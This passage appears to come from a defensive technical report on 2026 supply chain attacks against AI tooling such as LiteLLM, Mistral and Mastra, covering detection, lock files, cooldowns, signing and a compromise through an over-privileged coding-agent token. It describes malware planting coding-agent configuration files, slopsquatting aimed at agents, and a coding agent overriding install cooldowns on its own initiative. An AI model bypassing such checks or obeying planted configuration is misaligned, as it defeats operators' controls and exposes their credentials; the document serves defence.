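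PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. An early report, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), put the number at over 40,000.

PyPI used its download count to estimate what share of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning that nothing held them to an older version. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes come to about 780 a minute. That is about 46% of LiteLLM's normal rate of 1,700 a minute, based on 15 to 20 million downloads a week, so PyPI estimates that about 40–50% of installations were fetching the latest version.

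The estimate assumes that downloads that day ran at the weekly average. The attack was on a Tuesday during European working hours, when downloads may have been higher, which would make the unpinned share lower. With Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day, the share falls to about a third, which is still large for a package that handles so many keys. The number of downloads may also exceed the number of victims, because a build server that starts from an empty environment may download the package dozens of times a day, and a copy of 1.82.7 did nothing unless a program loaded the gateway code.

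People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build pinned the versions of its dependencies. Anyone who had installed another tool that accepted the newest LiteLLM was at risk. On the day of the attack, several agent projects, including CrewAI and OpenHands, proposed changes to exclude the two poisoned versions.

### The attacks of May and June

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The uploads took place between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC (GitHub, 2026), and an outside researcher reported them at about 19:50 (TanStack, *Postmortem*, 2026). The advisory entered GitHub's database at 00:12 UTC the next day, nearly five hours after the first upload. Nearly all the affected packages had other packages depending on them, so npm's rules prevented the maintainers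 from withdrawing them. The malicious files stayed installable for hours longer while the maintainers waited for npm's staff to act.

The TanStack packages were part of a larger campaign. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The PyPI releases were version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's library for calling its models and version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI, which checks a model's inputs and outputs. Both ran their malicious code when a program imported them on Linux, so a team that tested only the installation in an isolated environment would have seen nothing wrong.

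Malicious releases of Mistral's npm and PyPI packages were each available for about three hours, according to Mistral (2026). The npm versions were harmless because they called a file that did not exist, but the PyPI version worked. Mistral published a notice on 12 May. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the database entry for the PyPI release, is dated 18 May. A tool that relied on that entry would have had nothing to match for six days after Mistral's notice.

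The June attack hit Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building AI agents. The attackers took over a maintainer account that could publish all of its packages. They also created easy-day-js, a package that imitated a popular date library. Its first version, uploaded on 16 June, was harmless. The next version, uploaded at 01:01 UTC on 17 June, contained malware that ran during installation. About 20 minutes later, the attackers published new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. The only change to the main mastra package was the added dependency on easy-day-js.

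Microsoft (2026) attributes this attack to a North Korean state group it calls Sapphire Sleet. Its monitoring picked up the malicious version of easy-day-js six minutes after upload and the main Mastra package after eight minutes. Microsoft doesn't say how soon it recognised them as malicious or when npm removed them, so these figures can't be compared with PyPI's 2 hours and 32 minutes. Still, a service that examines new releases instead of waiting for advisories can pick them up within minutes. The attack was given away by the fact that someone using an anonymous email address had uploaded the mastra package by hand, whereas its earlier versions had come from an automated pipeline.

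Such attacks continued during the summer. A separate Microsoft report (2026) describes a 14 July compromise of the AsyncAPI packages on npm. On 4 August, attackers took over the account behind two families of caching libraries, keyv and cacheable. Marinho (2026) reported for the SANS Internet Storm Center, in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, that the malware then spread to more than 440 packages.

### Scanners as privileged dependencies

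A security scanner must read much of a project's code and configuration, and pipelines often give it more access than it needs. Snyk notes that the group behind the LiteLLM attack chose tools with broad access to automated systems. Besides Trivy and LiteLLM, the group attacked KICS, which scans infrastructure configuration for mistakes. Adding a scanner can therefore make a pipeline less safe if the scanner can read the keys used for publishing.

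To address this after the attack, LiteLLM pinned Trivy to version 0.69.3, began separating tests, security scans and publishing into different environments, and started replacing its stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Pinning a scanner's version does little to make its coverage outdated if the scanner, like pip-audit, fetches its advisories separately each time it runs.

TanStack's pipeline ran outsiders' code in a separate job with restricted permissions, but that job could write to a cache that the release job later used. The attackers put malicious files in the cache, waited for the release job to load them, and took a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory, so they didn't need a stored npm credential. A scanner such as pip-audit, or any other tool that a team adds for security, should therefore run in a job that has no publishing credentials and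 shares no writable cache with the release job.

### What a late audit can still find

Once an advisory exists, an audit can quickly identify which of an organisation's machines have the malicious release. This helps because the operators may not know they ever installed the package, as McMahon's case shows. However, the alert is easy to underestimate because pip-audit lists a malicious release in the same format as an accidental flaw. The team should treat such a match as a break-in rather than an update to schedule.

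The check itself can also set off the malware. pip-audit is a Python program, so running it in an environment that contains LiteLLM 1.82.8 would start the malicious code again. So would the pip command that LiteLLM recommends for checking the installed version. It is safer to disconnect the machine first and search its files for litellm_init.pth with a tool that doesn't use Python.

An audit of installed packages will miss a machine that no longer has the malicious version. Suppose a server installed 1.82.8 on 24 March and updated to the clean 1.83.0 on 30 March. An audit in April would not have matched the malware advisory, even though the attackers had probably had the server's keys for a week and the backdoor could still have been running. Build servers are even harder to check because many delete their environments after each job.

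The search therefore has to include records of past installations. LiteLLM published a user's scripts for finding the two versions in GitHub and GitLab build logs. Mistral tells its users to check lock files, container images, package caches and private mirrors as well. A team that saves a software bill of materials for every build can search those lists within minutes of an advisory.

A release free of malware can still have other vulnerabilities. After the attack, LiteLLM told users to return to 1.82.6 or an earlier version, which it had checked for malicious code. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that their investigation had so far found no way to attack the gateway without authentication. A month later, an advisory revealed that 1.82.6 had the database flaw CVE-2026-42208, which attackers could exploit without a valid key. Version 1.82.6 was still the right choice in March, when the alternative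 was known malware, but its users soon had to update again.

### After a malicious installation

Removing the package stops it from running again but may leave other malware in place. The LiteLLM backdoor was in the user's configuration folder, outside the package. The Mastra malware set itself to start whenever the user logged in to Windows, macOS or Linux, and on some Windows machines the attackers added a service with full system rights.

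The May malware could also spread through source code. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add configuration files for the editor VS Code and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to a victim's repositories. Opening one of those repositories in either program could then run the malware, even without installing a package. A team that cleans its machines but not its repositories can therefore reinfect itself.

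Some of this malware was designed to do further damage when victims follow the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials immediately. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that the May malware checked the stolen GitHub token every minute for 24 hours and deleted the user's home directory if the token stopped working. The August malware made the same check but ran a command of the attackers' choice if the token stopped working.

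Marinho recommends first disconnecting the machine from the network without turning it off, so that the malware can't send out more data or detect that the token has stopped working. The team should then save evidence, remove the malware and only then revoke the credentials. However, attackers can keep using stolen keys during the clean-up. If every affected machine is offline, Marinho's explanation implies that the team could start revoking keys from a clean computer straight away, as long as it doesn't reconnect a machine before cleaning it. This is reasonable when the keys give access to production systems, but risky if the team isn't sure it has found every affected machine.

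Marinho also advises rebuilding build servers and any machine known to have run the malware. A list of known malicious files may be incomplete, especially if the backdoor could download more programs.

The team then has to replace every credential that the malware could have read, not only those for the affected package. These include every secret in the state directory on an OpenClaw host, and the master key, provider keys and database password on a LiteLLM server. Replacing them gradually is dangerous, as the Trivy breach showed, because an old token that still works may let an attacker read the new ones.

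Finally, the team should check how the attackers used the old credentials by looking for unfamiliar activity in cloud logs and for package releases that nobody on the team made. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, faced a ransom incident after the TanStack attack. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an investigation completed on 27 May found that the intruders had reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. Grafana Labs then gave the security company Mandiant access to its logs for an independent check.

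## Lock files, waiting periods and install scripts

A team can avoid most of this clean-up if its installers never fetch a compromised release. A lock file keeps every package at a version the team has already chosen. A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore releases that are only hours or days old. Blocking install scripts stops a package from running its own code during installation. All three can work before an advisory exists, although a cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware before the wait ends.

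### How a lock file checks each download

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so if anyone changes the file, the hash changes too. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash using SHA-256, the algorithm pip recommends.

pip's *Secure installs* describes the check. The requirements file gives an exact version and at least one hash for each package. pip downloads the package file, calculates its hash and stops if the result isn't on the list. A package may need several hashes because maintainers often publish separate files for different operating systems. Once a single entry has a hash, pip demands an exact version and a hash for everything it installs, including transitive dependencies, since an attacker could otherwise use the one package that lacks a hash. An option added in pip 26.2 turns this rule off.

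PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, but pip doesn't accept it in place of a hash from the team's own records. An attacker who could replace the file on the server could also replace PyPI's hash.

Writing such a file by hand is error-prone. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the maker of a LiteLLM competitor, shows a sample line with LiteLLM's version and hash. Installing from a file with only that line would fail, because the file would have no hashes for LiteLLM's dependencies. PyPI recommends tools that generate the whole file, such as uv lock or pip-compile with its hash option. It warns that pip freeze doesn't produce a lock file, because the command records only names and versions.

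A list of exact versions without hashes would still have kept LiteLLM's users on 1.82.6 when the attackers uploaded 1.82.7. It is weaker than a list with hashes because maintainers can add files to a PyPI release after publishing it. Someone with a stolen publishing credential could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. An installer that checks only the version number might pick that file, but one that checks hashes would reject it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a restriction that mostly prevents this. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, and it tells users not to rely on the restriction until a formal standard defines it.

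The hash shows that a file is the one the team locked, not that it is safe. If a developer had updated a project's lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, it would have recorded LiteLLM 1.82.8 with its correct hash. Every build server would then have checked the malware against that hash, found a match and installed it.

A lock file therefore protects a project only until someone updates it, but it still helps a great deal because updates are much rarer than installations. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 152 minutes. A team that updated its lock file once a day at a random time had about an 11% chance of updating during that period, and a team that updated once a week had about a 1.5% chance. A build server that fetched the newest version for every job was almost certain to download a malicious version if it was busy that morning.

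Many packages don't fix the versions of their dependencies. Willison's *22 posts tagged "supply-chain"* cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. Loose restrictions are reasonable for a library, since one that requires an exact version of a dependency is hard to combine with other libraries. The application using the library therefore needs a lock file, which a globally installed OpenClaw usually lacks.

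A lock file can also cause an audit to miss dependencies. pnpm, an alternative to npm, can write a lock file with two documents. According to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, a scanner that reads only the first document reports no dependencies or vulnerabilities and gives no error. Teams that use pnpm should check that their scanner finds a package they know the project uses.

### The arithmetic of a cooldown

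A waiting period stops the installer from accepting a release until a set time after its upload. If the registry removes a malicious release within that time, the installer never accepts it. Otherwise, the installer can fetch the release from the end of the waiting period until its removal. The wait may also delay a needed security fix by up to its full length, unless the team exempts the fix.

With a three-day cooldown, d is 72 hours. The value of t was 2 hours and 32 minutes for LiteLLM and, according to PyPI, 3 hours and 42 minutes for Telnyx, a Python package that attackers poisoned after the same Trivy breach. The cooldown would have blocked both with more than 68 hours to spare, and one day would have been enough. For the Mastra packages, t is unknown.

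Installers apply the waiting period to each version separately, so the malicious version of easy-day-js was timed from its own release, even though the Mastra attackers had published a harmless version first.

Other malicious code has stayed hidden for much longer. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, contained a backdoor in a version released on 24 February 2024. An engineer disclosed it on 29 March, 34 days later. A three-day wait would still have left 31 days of exposure. Most users get XZ Utils through Linux distributions, not PyPI or npm, but a short wait would also fail to stop equally well-hidden code in a Python or JavaScript package.

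Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks in 2025. In eight of them, attackers had less than a week before discovery, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of the attacks. This evidence is indirect, because Woodruff did not compare teams that used a cooldown with teams that didn't. The sample also can't include undiscovered attacks, which have the longest detection times. Eight in ten therefore probably overestimates the share of all attacks that a cooldown would block, though it may be about right for hijacked releases of popular packages.

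The recorded times also suggest that short waiting periods may not be enough. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* states that registries remove most malicious releases within an hour, but both of PyPI's quarantines took more than two hours. According to Nesbitt, the code editor VS Code now delays automatic extension updates by two hours. That delay would be too short if its marketplace took as long as PyPI did to remove a bad release.

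### Current settings in pip, uv, npm and pnpm

The table shows how to set a three-day cooldown in the main Python and JavaScript installers. The details come from the current documentation for pip and npm (npm's *Config*), guides from pnpm and PyPI, and *Resolution* by Astral, which makes the Python installer uv. Nesbitt supplies the version numbers for uv and npm.

| Installer | Three-day setting | If the user sets nothing | How to let an urgent fix through |
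|---|---|---|---|
| pip, from 26.1 | uploaded-prior-to = P3D | No wait | Set the value to P0D for one command |
| uv, from 0.9.17 | exclude-newer = "3 days" | No wait | Set exclude-newer-package to false for that package |
| npm, from 11.10.0 | min-release-age=3 | No wait | Add the package to min-release-age-exclude (from 11.17) |
| pnpm, from 11 | minimumReleaseAge: 4320 | One day | Add the package or an exact version to minimumReleaseAgeExclude |

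npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes, so someone who copies the number 3 from one to the other gets a wait of three minutes.

pnpm's built-in wait is also weaker than it looks. If every version that fits the request is less than a day old, pnpm installs one anyway. It refuses only if the user has set the waiting period explicitly or switched on strict mode. An operator who is happy with one day should still write the value into the configuration.

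All four tools rely on a file's upload time, which some private registries don't supply. With such a registry, pip's setting has no effect and pnpm skips the check by default. uv, more safely, treats the file as unavailable. A company that installs through its own mirror may therefore believe it has a cooldown when it has none. The easiest test is to try installing a package released that day and see whether the installation is blocked.

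According to Astral's documentation, uv checks the upload time of each file, so the waiting period also applies to a malicious file added to an old release. The setting doesn't cover packages that uv fetches directly from a Git repository. npm 12 blocks Git dependencies by default, and pnpm blocks them when they are transitive.

Lock files and waiting periods interact differently in each tool. uv stores the cut-off time in its lock file and moves it forward only when it chooses versions again. Since version 26.2, pip has applied the waiting period to packages listed in the new pylock.toml format, according to pip's *Announcement*. pnpm checks every entry in the lock file against the waiting period at installation, so it catches a new release that somebody locked on a machine with weaker settings. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that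 failed this check because an update bot had locked a version of caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency with new releases almost every day, before the waiting period had passed.

### Security fixes that should not wait

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it delays urgent fixes along with other updates. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a project in which a 24-hour wait delayed an urgent security update until the team exempted the package.

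The delay can also be longer than d. Suppose a team installs updates every Monday and a fix appears on Sunday. Without a cooldown, the team gets the fix the next day. With a three-day cooldown, the installer skips the fix that day because it is only one day old, and the team gets it the following Monday, seven days later than without the cooldown.

Update bots avoid much of this problem. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose new versions to developers, skip the wait for security updates by default. Nesbitt notes that for these updates Dependabot also switches off pnpm's own wait, which would otherwise block the fix. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing any other new version.

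The bots can recognise a security update only if an advisory exists. A fix released without one goes through the same waiting period as any other release. But advisories often appear weeks after the fix, so a team that installs routine updates after three days would often have the fix well before an audit flagged the vulnerability.

npm doesn't make the exemption by itself. If the waiting period blocks a version that npm audit fix would install, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and returns a nonzero exit code. The build then fails visibly, and somebody has to decide whether to exempt the package.

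That exemption should be as narrow as possible. pnpm can exempt one exact version, while npm exempts every future release of a package with the given name. If a user adds openclaw to npm's list to get its security fixes at once, a poisoned OpenClaw release would also skip the wait. OpenClaw's dependencies would still have to be three days old, which keeps most of the protection but can make the installation fail if the fix requires a newer one. For pip, P0D removes the wait for every package the command fetches, so the user should name the exact version that contains the fix and avoid updating its dependencies in the same step.

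It makes sense to exempt a fix from the waiting period when an attacker can reach the flaw from the network without a valid key, as was the case with several LiteLLM flaws. Waiting three more days adds little risk when the flaw is deep in a library that the gateway hardly uses.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

A cooldown seems to depend on other people installing the release first. Larson (2026), in *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"*, acknowledges that cooldown users benefit from other people's work in reporting and removing malware. If everyone waited three days, malware in a release might still be undetected when they installed it.

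Supporters reply that security companies examine new releases without using them in their own products. pnpm's guide names Socket, Snyk, Xygeni and Aikido as companies that detect malicious packages early. Microsoft's monitoring detected the Mastra packages within minutes. In the Telnyx case, reports from people PyPI trusted triggered an automatic quarantine, although the whole process took longer than it did for LiteLLM.

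The LiteLLM attack gives the objection some support. McMahon discovered it because a bug crashed his machine, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. If they had all been using a cooldown, discovery would probably have taken longer, but probably not three days, since JFrog's scanner detected the release on the day of the attack. Universal cooldowns would therefore slow down some discoveries, but they would defeat their own purpose only if scanners missed the malware for the whole waiting period.

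Critics also call cooldowns "security theater" because attackers can simply wait, according to Socket, which sells package scanning. An attacker could publish code that does nothing harmful for a week and then downloads its real payload. But the code is public during that week, so scanners have time to examine it, and the attacker has to hide the payload mechanism from them as well as delay it. A cooldown is weak against an attacker who can do both, as the XZ Utils backdoor shows. The attackers in the LiteLLM, Telnyx, TanStack and Mastra cases made no such effort.

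### What blocking install scripts stops

An npm package can include scripts that run before, during or after its installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for the user's machine, but attackers also use them because they run even if the victim never starts the program or knows that the package is there.

pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and npm followed about eighteen months later, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. Users now have to approve the packages that need them. In pnpm, an installation fails if a dependency has an unapproved script, so nobody has to wonder why a package doesn't work. The change also blocks the automatic compilation of native modules, which will break some projects until their developers approve the packages concerned.

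By default, npm ties an approval to one exact version of a package. This default is worth keeping, because an attacker could put a malicious install script in a new version of a package that has always had a legitimate one. A global program such as OpenClaw has no project file to store approvals in, so the user can list approved packages in the allow-scripts setting instead. npm also has an option that runs every script regardless of approval, but the documentation strongly discourages using it.

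This control would have stopped the Mastra malware from running during installation, unless the user had approved easy-day-js. The attack happened in June 2026, shortly before npm changed its default.

Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM, Mistral and Guardrails AI releases on PyPI, whose code ran on import or when Python started. Such a block can't distinguish this code from the package's normal code, which the user wants to run.

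pip has a related setting. A Python package may come as source code, which can run commands while pip builds it, or as a ready-built file called a wheel. The option --only-binary :all: makes pip accept only wheels, so nothing from the package runs at that stage. But LiteLLM 1.82.8 was itself a wheel, and the harmful startup file was inside it.

Mozilla.ai recommends searching for startup files that contain code, but its suggested command starts Python to find the right folder. On an infected machine, this would set off the malware, just as running pip-audit would.

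Blocking install scripts is most useful when one machine installs a package and another runs it. With scripts blocked, a server that only builds container images can do so without running a dependency's code, and a scanner can examine each image before it reaches a machine with the gateway's keys.

### Packages that an agent installs while it works

These controls work best when a developer chooses, locks and audits the packages. But an agent with shell access can install a package at any time. To read an unusual file format, for example, it may create a temporary folder, install a library there and run it seconds later. The project's lock file doesn't apply to that folder, and the build-time audit has already finished.

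People can cause this without noticing, as McMahon did with his editor plugin. Text that an agent reads is probably another cause, since Li and colleagues found risky, though not necessarily malicious, installation commands far more often in skills' instructions than in their installation scripts.

Attackers can also exploit the fact that language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Willison quotes Nesbitt's definition of "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers one of these invented names and puts malware in the package. A coding agent's command to install that package would previously have failed, but now it installs the malware.

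A lock file offers little protection against a package name the agent invents, because a package added for the first time has no saved hash. A cooldown helps only if someone finds the malware during the wait. That is less likely for an obscure package, one of about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI each day, than for a hijacked release of LiteLLM, which thousands of machines fetched within minutes. The attacker can also register the name long before any agent asks for it, so the cooldown may already have passed. The best protection is a list of permitted packages, since an invented name won't be on it.

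The waiting period and script rules should apply at least to the whole machine the agent runs on, not just to one project. PyPI recommends setting cooldowns globally. Each tool needs its own configuration. For example, pnpm 11 no longer reads npm's global configuration file, so an npm cooldown set there doesn't cover an agent that uses pnpm. If the agent works in a sandbox, the settings have to be inside it, because tools there may not be able to read files in the user's home directory.

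Environment variables can fail in a similar way. *Dependency cooldown*, a guide for the Python program installer pipx, suggests setting the waiting period in the user's shell profile, but a gateway that runs as a background service usually doesn't load that profile. The operator should set the variable in the service's own configuration and test it by having the agent request a very recent release.

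An agent that writes its own command lines can override even a machine-wide waiting period. In npm, a command-line option overrides every configuration file, and pip and uv also accept options that remove the wait. If an installation fails because a package is too new, a capable agent can find the option that makes it succeed, even without a hostile instruction. Telling the agent not to do this may help, but doesn't prevent it.

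An operator can enforce a control only by putting it where the agent can't change it. Mozilla.ai recommends a private mirror that serves only approved versions. The firewall on the agent's machine must also block the public registries, or the agent can bypass the mirror by naming another address. The mirror can apply the waiting period itself, which also solves the problem of missing upload times. Nesbitt describes a public example for Ruby, in which the package server gem.coop offers an address that holds back new releases for 48 hours without any setting on the user's machine.

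The drawback is that the agent can no longer install whatever it needs without someone approving the addition. This will seldom matter for an assistant that mostly handles email and invoices. If a coding agent tries out new libraries every day, it may be more practical to let it install them in a disposable sandbox that holds no provider keys, publishing credentials or logged-in accounts, and to require approval only when a package moves into the real project.

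## What signatures and build records prove

Before moving a package into the real project, the team can also check where it came from. A hash in a lock file shows that the package hasn't changed since the team chose it, but not who made it. A digital signature can help identify the maker. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that file. How much a signature proves depends on who holds the private key and what they check before signing.

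### What npm audit signatures checks

The npm registry signs every release it accepts. The signature covers the package's name, version and file hash. The command `npm audit signatures` fetches the registry's public keys and checks the signature of each installed package. It doesn't check for known vulnerabilities, so it can't replace an ordinary `npm audit`.

A package fails npm's signature check if somebody altered it between the registry and the user, for example on a company's mirror. An intruder who also replaced the hash still couldn't produce npm's signature for the new one. But npm signs whatever an authorised account uploads, so a malicious release published from a stolen account, like those of Mastra in June, also gets a valid signature.

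The same command also checks provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and build system produced a package. Many packages don't have one. npm reports how many packages have a verified attestation but doesn't treat a missing one as an error, so a team that looks only at the exit code won't notice when a package that has always had an attestation lacks one. pnpm has an optional trust policy that rejects such a release.

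### What a provenance attestation proves

An attestation contains the hash of the package file, the source repository and commit, and the workflow, which is the file of instructions that the build service followed. The build job usually signs it through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, in these steps:

1. The build service gives the running job an identity token that names its repository and workflow.
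2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the identity token.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to the workflow.
4. The job signs the attestation, the signature goes into a public log, and the job discards the private key.

This is called keyless signing because nobody has to store a key, although the job uses one briefly. It is the default in cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images.

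To verify the attestation, a user's tool calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the attestation. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Finally, it must compare the workflow named in the certificate with the one the user expects. This is essential because anyone can get a certificate for their own workflow. The example in GitLab's *Use Sigstore for keyless signing and verification* requires the exact path of the pipeline file and its branch, and verification fails if a slash is missing.

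A valid attestation is evidence that a particular workflow, running at a particular commit in a particular repository, produced this exact file. It doesn't show that the commit's code is harmless or that the person who started the workflow had permission to do so. It also doesn't show that all the code in the package came from that commit, since a workflow can download code from elsewhere while it runs.

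A container image signature made with a stored key proves even less. It shows only that someone with access to the key signed an image with this digest, the hash that identifies its contents. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* says only that verification "identifies who signed the image". Sigstore advises publishers to sign the digest rather than a tag such as "latest", because a tag can point to a different image by the time they sign it.

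### Trusted publishing

The March attack depended on an exposed upload token, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory. Trusted publishing, which PyPI and npm support, makes such a long-lived token unnecessary.

The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, it sends the registry an identity token from the build service. The registry verifies the token, checks that the repository and workflow names in it match the maintainer's settings, and returns an upload token for that package. On PyPI, the upload token expires after 15 minutes, so an attacker can't use a copy found in an old log.

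Setting up trusted publishing doesn't cancel a project's existing upload tokens, so the maintainer has to revoke them. It also makes the source repository more valuable to an attacker, because anyone who can change and run the named workflow can publish a release without a registry password.

### LiteLLM's new pipeline

LiteLLM announced its rebuilt pipeline on 30 March, six days after the attack. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments, and that the release process had its own repository, which a compromised scanner could not access. LiteLLM used trusted publishing for its PyPI releases. It also began signing its container images with cosign and made its Docker release tags permanent, so nobody could point an existing tag at a different image. It planned to add build provenance but had not yet done so.

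These changes addressed the March attack well. LiteLLM had written in *Security Townhall Updates* that users should be able to verify a release even when someone published malicious ones with stolen registry credentials. By July, according to its *July Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM had also added a security scan that every proposed code change had to pass, a block on dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and a scan of the finished container image.

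Dholakia hoped the new pipeline would give users confidence that releases were "safe and from us". LiteLLM said that on 21 October the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, so the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline but was not safe.

### How the attackers published version 1.107.0

LiteLLM posted updates during the investigation and later found that some of them were wrong. The final account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

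The attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't reliably remove it from GitHub, and Wang's account still links to this one.

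The key worked for another four and a half months. On 10 October, the attackers used it to enter the agent platform, where they found the agents' GitHub token. This token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, although the agents only needed to propose changes. It also let the attackers avoid two-factor authentication, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has logged in and doesn't ask for it again before sensitive actions.

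The attackers now had full control of every repository. In internal repositories, they added workflows that sent them the secrets available to the build jobs, including the tokens of two engineers. They also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

They then tried to make the release repository fetch the LiteLLM package from their own repository. They first proposed this as an ordinary change but couldn't get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

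The only remaining barrier was release approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attackers started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

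The malicious version was published at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. In March, users of the official container image had been safe, but this time the image was compromised too.

Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran whenever Python started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had done in March. It stole credentials, including the provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database. A background program repeated the theft every hour and downloaded more code to run.

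### Why the March hardening failed

The attackers didn't need a PyPI token, because they started the workflow that PyPI already trusted. Isolating the security scans made no difference, because the attack didn't involve a scanner. The scans of proposed changes didn't cover the malicious code, which came from a different repository, and a scan for known vulnerabilities couldn't detect it because no advisory matched it.

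On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attackers had to "compromise multiple independent security controls". Wang's account suggests the controls were less independent than that. The owner's token could override the review rule, and Wang concedes that it could also have relaxed or removed the approval rule. Once the attackers had that token, they could switch off every technical control LiteLLM had left.

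The restrictions still helped. The review rule blocked the attackers' first attempt and forced them to use the owner's token in a way that left conspicuous entries in the audit log. Wang believes they used the engineers' tokens for the release to avoid leaving more. If the office device had still been required, they would have had to switch off a second safeguard, giving LiteLLM another chance to notice. But a log entry helps only if it triggers an alert that someone reads, and the attackers had held the owner's token for 11 days.

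The simplest defences would have been the most effective. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route, and a restricted token for the agents would have prevented an attacker who broke into the agent platform from controlling every repository. Anyone who runs coding agents should give an agent that only proposes changes its own account, with no right to alter repository settings or publish releases.

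### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was sure the attackers hadn't touched. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attackers had reached.

It replaced the image-signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November. Users therefore need a different check depending on when LiteLLM published the image:

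| Image published | What to verify | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release of 1.107.0 on 21 October | The original signing key | Don't trust this key on any later image |
| 24 October to 15 November | The replacement key | The command for keyless images won't work |
| Since keyless signing began on 15 November | The exact release workflow and GitHub as the token's issuer | The command for stored keys won't work |

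Keyless signing removes a key that an attacker could copy and use for months. It also records each signature in a public log, so LiteLLM's maintainers can look for signatures they don't recognise. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the attackers changed the release repository. If the genuine workflow had run from that repository's main branch, Sigstore would have issued the expected certificate.

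Operators can make the check compulsory. On Kubernetes, Sigstore's Policy Controller rejects any LiteLLM image without a matching signature. An image passes if its signature matches any permitted key or workflow, so LiteLLM tells operators to remove the replacement key from the policy once all their images use keyless signatures. Google's Binary Authorization can't check these signatures, and Amazon's cloud has no built-in check for cosign signatures at deployment. Operators there can run cosign in their deployment pipeline, then deploy the image by its digest so nobody can swap it after the check.

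### Which attacks these checks would expose

Provenance checks are good at exposing a direct upload like the one in March. The attackers had a PyPI token but did not control a LiteLLM release workflow, so they couldn't have produced an attestation naming one. But a missing attestation is suspicious only if earlier releases had one and the user's tools require it. LiteLLM had not yet adopted trusted publishing in March, so users had no reason to expect an attestation on version 1.82.7. The same check could have exposed the Mastra releases, which someone uploaded by hand, if the earlier automated releases had attestations.

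Checking attestations would not have helped with the TanStack packages in May, which reportedly carried valid ones. The attackers' code ran inside the real release job, so it could use that job's identity. An attestation from the job would have pointed to TanStack's own repository and a commit that contained no malware, so even a user who read every line of the source at that commit would have found nothing wrong.

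The October release would also have passed. The image had a genuine LiteLLM signature, and an attestation for the PyPI files would have named the genuine release workflow.

Comparing the published files with the public source code could have exposed the tampering. Singh compared every file in the source archive of 1.107.0 with LiteLLM's repository and found that the archive didn't match the commit tagged as version 1.107.0. The version number in that commit was 1.108.0. The archive was closer to a later commit, but with five files edited. Four of the edits also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added a line instructing the build tool to copy an extra folder into the installable packages. That line was in no public commit. The folder was missing from the source archive, so a reviewer who read only the archive would have seen one odd line and none of the malware.

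Few operators can do this for every update, and the harmless edits show that even legitimate releases don't always match their source exactly. A security company can do it once for everyone, but this takes time. Singh published his analysis on the day of the attack, and PyPI's copy of 1.107.0 was available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. A one-day cooldown would therefore have kept it off machines whose owners had checked nothing.

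## Who can reach a gateway that listens only on loopback

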